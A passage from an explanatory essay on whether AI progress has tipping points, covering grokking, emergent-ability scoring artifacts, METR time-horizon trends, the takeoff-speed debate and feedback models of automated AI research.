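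But the stability calculation in the same paper implies slowing down. Close to the even spread, each round multiplies a small deviation by (1 − β)α, which reaches 1 at the threshold. If small random shocks with variance s² arrive each round, this factor is also the autocorrelation between rounds, and the variance of the deviation is s²/(1 − factor²). With β = 0.02, the threshold is at α = 1.02, and both signals rise as follows.

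| α | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.3 s² |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 4.5 s² |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 25 s² |

An observer who tracks only overall diversity may see less of this, because diversity hardly changes when the shares become slightly uneven. The cause is the choice of measurement, not the type of transition.

Truong and Truong also class the fold as a second-order transition. Yet in the two-valley fold described at the start, recovery slows before a large drop, so slowing and a jump can occur together. A warning depends on whether the old state vanishes or a chance shock pushes the system out while that state is still stable. First-order transitions can happen either way.

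*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that grokking is a case of chance escape. Ersoy and Wiesner used networks with 170 weights, simple enough that they could calculate the whole loss surface. For each feature a network could learn, the loss consists of the error, which falls as the feature's strength λ grows, and a penalty on large weights. In their three-layer networks, the penalty is proportional to λ^(2/3). When λ is near zero, the penalty grows faster than the error falls, so a feature that the network hasn't learned tends to stay unlearned. A barrier separates this state from the better state in which the feature is present.

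Researchers deliberately started some networks in the worse state, where training can get trapped. A network with an ordinary random start learned the task in about 10 epochs, while one that started in the trap stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. Only the noise from the random batches could carry it over the barrier. Larger steps and smaller batches make training noisier, and the average time to escape fell exponentially as noise increased, as the theory of chance escape predicts.

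This model contains both kinds of transition. If someone slowly raised the penalty, the learned state would eventually vanish in a fold, and slowing down should come before the loss of the feature. But the unlearned state exists at every positive penalty, so a network trapped there always depends on chance to learn the feature. Variance and autocorrelation would therefore give no warning of learning, although they might warn of forgetting.

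It is uncertain how much of grokking works this way. In the experiments, networks were put in the trap on purpose, and networks with an ordinary start avoided it. Ersoy and Wiesner cite a rival study that found no barrier and explained grokking as slow relaxation, like the settling of glass. The steady hidden progress of networks learning modular addition also looks more like gradual drift than a long wait in one state.

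Howe's thirty runs all learned between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If a single chance escape determined when a network learned, the waits would vary about as much as their average length, but they varied far less. Induction heads in those networks seem to form through a sequence with a fairly regular pace, which is probably why forecasting them works.

### What repeated training makes possible

Howe ran 118 small language models on a single graphics card, including ones that could never acquire the ability. That comes close to the repeated experiments that Boettiger and Hastings recommended and that climate scientists can't run. Researchers can also read every weight in a network at every training step and change one part to see whether the jump still happens.

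Developers lose much of this advantage with their largest models because, as Howe points out, they have one run and no blocked copies to compare it with. They could calibrate an alarm on small models, but Howe's fixed lead failed when the learning rate changed, and moving to a larger model changes much more than the learning rate.

Of the five conditions, training best meets the one on measurement. Researchers can measure every internal quantity, although they still have to know which one to watch. The noise can also stay fairly steady in controlled experiments, because the batch size and learning rate are fixed. In large runs, developers often change both, which changes the noise and the pace together.

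The other conditions for a tipping point fit badly. Internal measures show that the network keeps changing during the plateau before grokking, even though the plateau looks stable from outside. There is usually no slow outside driver either, since the jump comes while the settings stay fixed. There is also no good evidence that the old state loses stability before the jump, and in Ersoy and Wiesner's model it doesn't. Rising variance in a training run would therefore be hard to interpret, and steady variance would not rule out a jump.

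The successful forecasts relied on knowing which component an ability needs and watching for it to form. Induction heads have a known precursor, but nobody has identified one for most of the abilities that worry developers.

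## Jumps in test scores as models grow

Howe's forecasts concern a single network during training. Developers also want to know what the next, larger model will be able to do, and they usually judge this from charts that compare finished models of different sizes. On some tests, scores stay flat across many sizes and then rise sharply. If these jumps are real thresholds, a dangerous ability could appear just as suddenly.

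### Abilities missing from smaller models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. The paper measures size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. Scores then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² operations, in a version with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

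Test scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise at larger sizes. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without a major change in design.

An ability can appear at different sizes in different model families, as it did in GPT-3 and LaMDA. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower the size needed.

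### How the choice of score can create a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

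Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. Raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 then raises the expected score from 0.12 to 0.82. Someone who saw only the final score could think the model had suddenly learned the task, even though a count of wrong steps would show steady improvement.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most reported jumps arise from how answers are scored. They scored GPT-3 models' answers to two arithmetic tasks in two ways. The share of entirely correct answers jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly.

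Small tests also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. A model that gets each digit right 30 percent of the time will get a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified there. One requires the answer to match a target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, the jumps in its scores disappeared.

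### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four tests were two sets of school and professional exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

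This threshold remained when they used the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous score. The Brier score improved earlier, but models above the threshold did no better than a guesser, who gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A Brier score can therefore improve just because a model has stopped being confidently wrong, which may weaken the LaMDA result.

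Du and colleagues found that performance starts to improve once loss falls to 2.2 and then rises gradually. They call this threshold a tipping point, although their curves show no jump there. The 2.2 figure applies only to their training data and their way of dividing text into tokens.

For mathematical reasons, some tasks require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a certain number of layers, under any scoring method.

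Random variation between training runs can also produce jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random starting points. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of runs that had learned a general method and one of runs that hadn't. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped when successes began to outnumber failures. A chart with one run per size can show a jump wherever neighboring runs fall in different clusters.

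The two clusters remained under a continuous score, so they aren't an effect of strict marking. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in real language models after resetting part of the network and retraining it from 80 random starting points. With the same mix of data, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters on an exam-style test, while nearly all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model relearned the format of the questions. The jump is therefore real for a single model, but the probability of success changes smoothly with size, except that successful runs first appear suddenly at some minimum size.

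A smooth score may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the outcome policymakers care about may itself be all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line in twenty may not run, and a break-in that fails at the last step yields nothing. The last column of the table above shows what someone who depends on the result experiences. Smooth progress in the middle column helps only if someone measures it beforehand and knows how many steps the task has.

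### Predicting the next jump

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability will appear, using models that don't yet have it. They first gave weak models extra training on the task (finetuning), which made the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in less capable models. With more finetuning data, it appeared at a still higher loss. They fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it back to almost no finetuning data to predict the loss at which models without finetuning would acquire the ability. On four standard tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases, the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), so this would give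 roughly a year's notice.

Trends in small models' test scores often fail to predict how larger models will score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, scores jumped, fell, moved up and down, or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) both review the problem and conclude that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity but don't remove it.

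More detailed measurements can help forecast test scores. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fed models an expert's written solution and recorded the probabilities the models gave to each next word. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the right steps once it has the earlier ones. Using the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model, Patel and colleagues predicted its accuracy on ten tests at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from compute. However, their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and they studied a single training run. They also forecast the level of a score, which is easier than forecasting when a missing ability will appear.

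All these methods require someone to have named the ability and written a test for it, so they offer no protection against an ability that nobody thought to test.

### Is overall progress speeding up?

Jumps on single tests could still average out to steady progress overall. The best-known measure of overall progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model is expected to complete in 50 percent of attempts. The tasks are mostly in software.

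| Estimate | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, as of January 2026 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, as of January 2026 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The first two estimates are from METR (2026). The third is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The growth rate has itself increased, so the measured trend is faster than exponential, but it shows no obvious break.

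In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported that progress had been somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Some people had expected a break in the trend, and the post said there had been reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by then, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

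A model released in early 2026 appeared to jump ahead of the trend, but its horizon was measured too imprecisely to tell whether it had. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had recently forecast 24 hours for the end of the year and now thought that much too low. The trend since 2023 would have predicted about 7.5 hours for the new model, which was within the 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test.

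The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

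METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When models designed new evaluations for AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The steep trend therefore mainly describes work that a computer can check.

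Combined indices put many tests on a common scale. The index from the research group Epoch AI gives each model one ability value and each test one difficulty value. A model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty, so the score can shoot up while overall ability grows steadily. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the best models' ability had accelerated, rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

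### Sudden change in mathematics

Mathematics in 2026 shows how much a field can change even when progress follows a smooth trend. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced, including a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. They also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof.

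Such results could arrive together even if underlying ability improves smoothly. A proof is an extreme all-or-nothing task. If it has 1,000 steps, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right will almost never complete it (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). At 99.9 percent it succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and at 99.99 percent about 90 percent. Real models can correct mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but their success rate rises about as steeply.

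The change is even steeper when answers are easy to check. When a computer can verify a proof, failed attempts waste only computing time. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a model that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, so 1,000 attempts could soon cost what 100 do now.

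The difficulty of the problems also matters. If the open problems in some field of mathematics would each take an expert between one and four years, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would cover that range in about seven months. Mathematicians in the field would see almost no results and then many within months, even though the horizon kept doubling at the same rate.

This calculation shows that a smooth trend is compatible with a sudden change. It doesn't show that mathematical ability grew smoothly, because METR's trend comes mainly from software. The change in mathematics is abrupt, and it is irreversible in the sense that proved theorems stay proved. But neither property requires a tipping point, because the change lasts even if the results lead to no further results.

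### The dispute over continuous progress

Researchers disagreed about this long before 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that progress will be continuous, though very fast. Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The essay's strongest argument is that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Competing investors will then fund improvements until the easy gains are gone, so a large jump would require everyone to have overlooked something valuable.

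Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects sharper change. His strongest argument is that a quantity can change smoothly and still have abrupt consequences. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in structure, but only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. Someone tracking brain size would have had little reason to expect this.

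Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so large gains were available once human ancestors began to benefit from it. AI companies deliberately pursue useful abilities, so they are less likely to leave such gains unused. This is a good reply for abilities that companies measure and can sell, but it is weaker for abilities that arise as a by-product, including some of the dangerous ones.

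There is some historical evidence for both. In a 2020 survey, the research group AI Impacts found ten events that each advanced some measure of technology by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons did this for the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 ship far larger than any before it, did it for ship size. Large discontinuities therefore happen, but a record on one measure need not transform anything, as with the *Great Eastern*, which lost money. AI Impacts looked largely at cases that people already suspected of being discontinuous, so its count doesn't show how common discontinuities are.

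In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky also compared forecasts for whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, but it is evidence about the speed of progress more than its continuity, because an ability can arrive early even if progress is smooth.

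The time-horizon data support Christiano's view of capabilities so far, while mathematics supports Yudkowsky's point about consequences. Genewein and colleagues suggest something in between, a series of transformative changes across different fields instead of one step. People who have to prepare may experience the change in each field as discontinuous even if no overall index ever jumps.

### What a tipping point would add

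A steep curve indicates a tipping point only if the system has a second stable state and a feedback that carries it there. The climate test for this is hysteresis, in which reversing the driver to the point where the change began does not undo the change. If a developer trains smaller models from scratch in the same way, they lack the ability below about the size where it first appeared, because nothing carries it over from the larger model. By this test, jumps with model size are steep responses rather than tipping points.

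Zhao and colleagues' two clusters look more like two stable states, since models of the same size can fall into either. But each model has a fixed size, so no model moves between clusters as size increases. The clusters suggest that training can settle into either of two states, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's account of grokking, and that a model's size changes the probability of each.

The five conditions for a warning mostly fail here. Researchers get a new data point only when a company releases a model. There is no stable state to return to, because nothing pulls an unusually good model back toward the trend. There is therefore no recovery time to compare with the speed of the driver. That driver is effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which Genewein and colleagues say grows roughly tenfold a year. There is also no sign that an old state loses stability before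 a score jumps.

Measurement is a particular problem because models keep becoming too capable for the tests. An analyst could find rising variance around METR's trend in early 2026 simply because the test had too few hard tasks. Adding harder tasks would then reduce the variance again.

Overall progress could still have a tipping point if more capable AI sped up further progress enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The main candidate for this feedback is AI that does AI research.

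## AI that automates AI research

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the idea to the early computer scientist I. J. Good. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would "unquestionably" set off such an explosion, because it could design better machines than people can. But better designers don't guarantee faster progress, since each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the gains in design ability outweigh the added difficulty. The point where the two balance is a threshold, and jumps in test scores have no threshold of this kind.

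### Better researchers and harder problems

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips. Let r be the number of times it doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Suppose a field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far and r = 1. The next three doublings of efficiency take another 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 researcher-years respectively, so a company with a fixed human staff would wait twice as long for each doubling as for the last.

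If AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. At r = 1, twice the workforce does twice the work in the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, with a workforce twice as large, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. In this table the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace from software improvements alone. Ten doublings make AI about 1,000 times as efficient.

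| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5.4 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6 days | 1.2 years |

Below r = 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. Above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so in the formula infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about 3.4 years at r = 1.2 and 1.3 years at r = 2. Real progress can't do that, because at some point either the remaining improvements will become too hard to find, which brings r below 1, or something other than research labour will limit the pace. The formula doesn't show how much progress would happen before then.

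### Estimates of r

If research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared these rates in several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which puts r above 1. They concluded from this that the first systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips.

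The value of r depends heavily on which kind of progress one measures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast efficiency grows. Estimates for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, range from 1.5-fold a year in small models to 3-fold. One estimate for the whole development process is 10-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If we take 2.5-fold as the yearly growth in effort, r is 0.4 for 1.5-fold efficiency growth, 1.2 for 3-fold and 2.5 for 10-fold.

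The most prominent recent assessment is Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper relies on a study of three subfields of AI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values at which progress would fizzle out.

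The true value of r in a software explosion could be lower than these estimates. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and that some software ideas work well only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. If analysts credit researchers with progress that needed more chips, they will overestimate r for when the number of chips hardly grows. But r could also be higher, because the estimates leave out most improvements made after pretraining.

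To work out how fast progress would accelerate, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much having more researchers working at once speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Their ratio, λ/β, is r. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β). Averaging over the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

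That schedule is less certain than the acceleration itself, because whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume it makes progress less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years with a λ of 1, and more than three and a half years with a λ of 0.5.

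The schedule may also be too slow, because it starts from today's pace and full automation could itself bring a large jump in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of about ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert will cost no more to run than today's models do.

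### How much of the research AI does now

No company has reached the full automation described above. The most detailed public measurement comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from below 1 percent in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was, from 0 to 5. "Leading" means level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general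 instruction and people only supervise. No category reached level 5, at which AI works without people. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but Anthropic's own model did the rating, and a model may misjudge how much people contributed. More importantly, the share of tasks AI does is not a measure of speed. If AI did its 26 percent instantly and the remaining 74 percent took people as long as before, the whole process would run at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process nobody has sped up comes to limit the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

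Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much companies have automated. In some settings the best systems are better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work, but GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve. Chan and colleagues judge that AI will probably do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, but that today's productivity gains are below the level an explosion requires.

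### What could stop the feedback

Sceptics mainly argue that AI research needs chips as well as researchers, because new training methods have to be tested. With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite work suggesting that a software explosion is impossible if the experiments needed to make progress grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help in that case, because they would reduce the compute needed for a given experiment but make the training runs larger by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and they may learn to do so more widely. Eth and Davidson also note that algorithmic progress has reduced the compute needed for a given kind of experiment. Nobody yet has the data to decide between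 these views.

Training time is another constraint, since a leading training run can take three months or more. In the table above, the third doubling at r = 2 already takes less time than that, so progress could stay on that schedule only if each new model brought several doublings at once or training became much quicker. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to shorten training. A company can also keep improving a model after its initial training.

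Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) examines this limit. Ord defines the generation time as the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, and proves that capability can't go to infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks toward zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, because each trip may bring a larger gain than the last. Ord thinks it more likely that progress would climb from today's exponential pace to a much faster one, hold that pace for a while, and then level off. This argument counters predictions of unlimited growth but gives little reassurance about safety, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would, as Ord says, bring a decade's progress every year.

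AI could also speed up only part of the work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, since several observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues show how such progress could stall. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power, eliminating one's share only doubles overall efficiency. They expect growth spurts of this sort. They also consider an explosion confined to work that a computer can check, such as optimising code, which would leave much of the economy behind.

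Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. Their model includes a second feedback, in which AI raises economic output and the extra money pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. The model breaks down at that point, but the simulation shows that even small advances outside software can matter.

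Someone who expects these obstacles to delay full automation can still take an early explosion seriously. A forecaster whose median date for full automation is 2040 thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after then, and could consistently give a 20 percent chance to an explosion before 2029.

### A chain reaction more than a collapse

The Atlantic circulation may tip because a stable state disappears. AI research has no such stable state. Capability grows both before and after the threshold, but after it each gain produces a larger one. Nuclear chain reactions and epidemics behave this way, and Ord takes the term "generation time" from them. In a block of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction grows by itself if each split leads to more than one further split on average, and every chain dies out if it leads to fewer than one.

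Measuring partial automation makes the comparison exact. Suppose a 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises total research effort by s percent, and the extra effort eventually brings a further gain of r × s percent. Each gain then leads to another k times as large, where k = r × s, and the threshold is k = 1. When AI does all the research and its effort grows in step with its efficiency, s is 1, so the threshold becomes r = 1. If r were 1.4, the feedback would sustain itself once s passed about 0.71, before AI had taken over all the research. Even full automation would leave k at 0.7 if r were 0.7, and no explosion would follow. Automation is the driver in this case because it raises s, while r determines whether there is a threshold to cross.

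This threshold lacks the hysteresis that usually marks a climate tipping point. If people took AI out of the research process after crossing it, s would fall, k would drop below 1, and the runaway growth would stop, much as control rods stop a reactor. They wouldn't need to go far back past the point where the growth began. But most of the results, including the more capable systems, would remain, just as heat and radioactive waste remain after a reactor shuts down. This assumes that people could still withdraw the AI when they wanted to.

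Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a similar threshold in detail and finds that the growth path does lose stability there. In the model, a laboratory that gets ahead of its usual trend has used up some of the easier ideas, so its next gains are harder and its lead shrinks. AI feedback counteracts this effect. Burtsev defines a "recursive reproduction number" as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small lead fades if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. As the number rises to 1, the rate at which the laboratory returns to its trend falls smoothly to zero. This is critical slowing down, although the return is to a growth path rather than a fixed level.

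Crossing the threshold would be hard to notice because nothing changes suddenly there. Just above it, the number of leads grows very slowly, which looks like ordinary acceleration. Fast progress doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, because in the simplest version of the model, more money and chips speed up research without changing the reproduction number.

Burtsev simulated how long AI would take to get from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, each defined as an arbitrary level of capability. Burtsev assumes it would take 72 years without feedback. Feedback too weak to cross the threshold cuts this to 53 years. Feedback that pushes the number slightly above 1 for a time cuts it to 12, and the strongest feedback tested cuts it to less than half a year. In every run that crosses the threshold, the number later falls back below 1 as ideas run out. Burtsev chose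 the inputs to illustrate the possibilities, so the years aren't forecasts.

### What warning the threshold could give

A process that approaches k = 1 should give one kind of warning that doesn't depend on variance or autocorrelation. What follows is an inference from the arithmetic of feedback, and nobody has yet established it as a way of forecasting AI. If an advance causes a fraction k of a further advance, which causes a fraction k of another, the total is

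1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The sum, 1/(1 − k), is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. The same sum gave the total warming from the loss of Arctic sea ice, with the loop gain in place of k. As AI research approached the threshold, an improvement of a given size would therefore lead to more and more total progress.

Nuclear engineers use this relation when they load fuel into a reactor. They place a steady source of neutrons in the core and count the neutrons as they add fuel. The inverse of the count is proportional to 1 − k, so they can plot it against the amount of fuel and estimate where it will reach zero. They can also pause after each addition until the count settles.

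AI research doesn't allow for waiting. If one trip around the loop takes six months, as Burtsev assumes, an advance at k = 0.9 takes three years to produce half of its total effect. At k = 0.99 it takes 34 years. After one year, or two trips, the running total is 2.7 at k = 0.9 and 3.3 at k = 1.1. Few measures of AI progress are precise enough to tell these two processes apart by then, even though the first will die out and the second will run away. The large multipliers would appear only if k stayed close to 1 for years.

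It's more practical to estimate k from its parts, and Cunningham and colleagues have made a first attempt. They measure capability with Epoch AI's combined index and calculate that the feedback sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, based on the productivity gains that engineers report. The ratio of the two gives a k of roughly 0.6, which makes the total effect 2.5 times the initial one. They add that the figure has been rising. METR, which employs two of them, describes the calibration as very loose and says that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

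A small error in k matters more as k grows. At 12 percent per point, k would be 0.8 and the total effect 5. At 15 percent, the effect would have no limit. An estimate of 13.5 percent, give or take 1.5, would be compatible with both a fivefold effect and an explosion. Ord objects more broadly that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out growth to infinity, because the strength of the feedback may change later. This objection is right about where an explosion would end, but a k above 1 would be important even if it lasted only a year.

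Better estimates require information that companies mostly don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on how this spending is divided. A company could also give a new model to some of its research teams a few months before the others and compare the teams' output. This would measure the effect of better AI on research, which is the first step of the loop, without relying on what engineers say about their own productivity.

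Someone looking only at one company's figures could still miss that the threshold had been crossed, because companies learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal k of 0.7, and each advance in one also causes 0.4 of an advance in the other. Each is well below the threshold alone, but together they have a k of 1.1, which is above it. Burtsev shows that this can happen with any number of laboratories if advances in each cause enough advances in the others.

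### The comparison with epidemics

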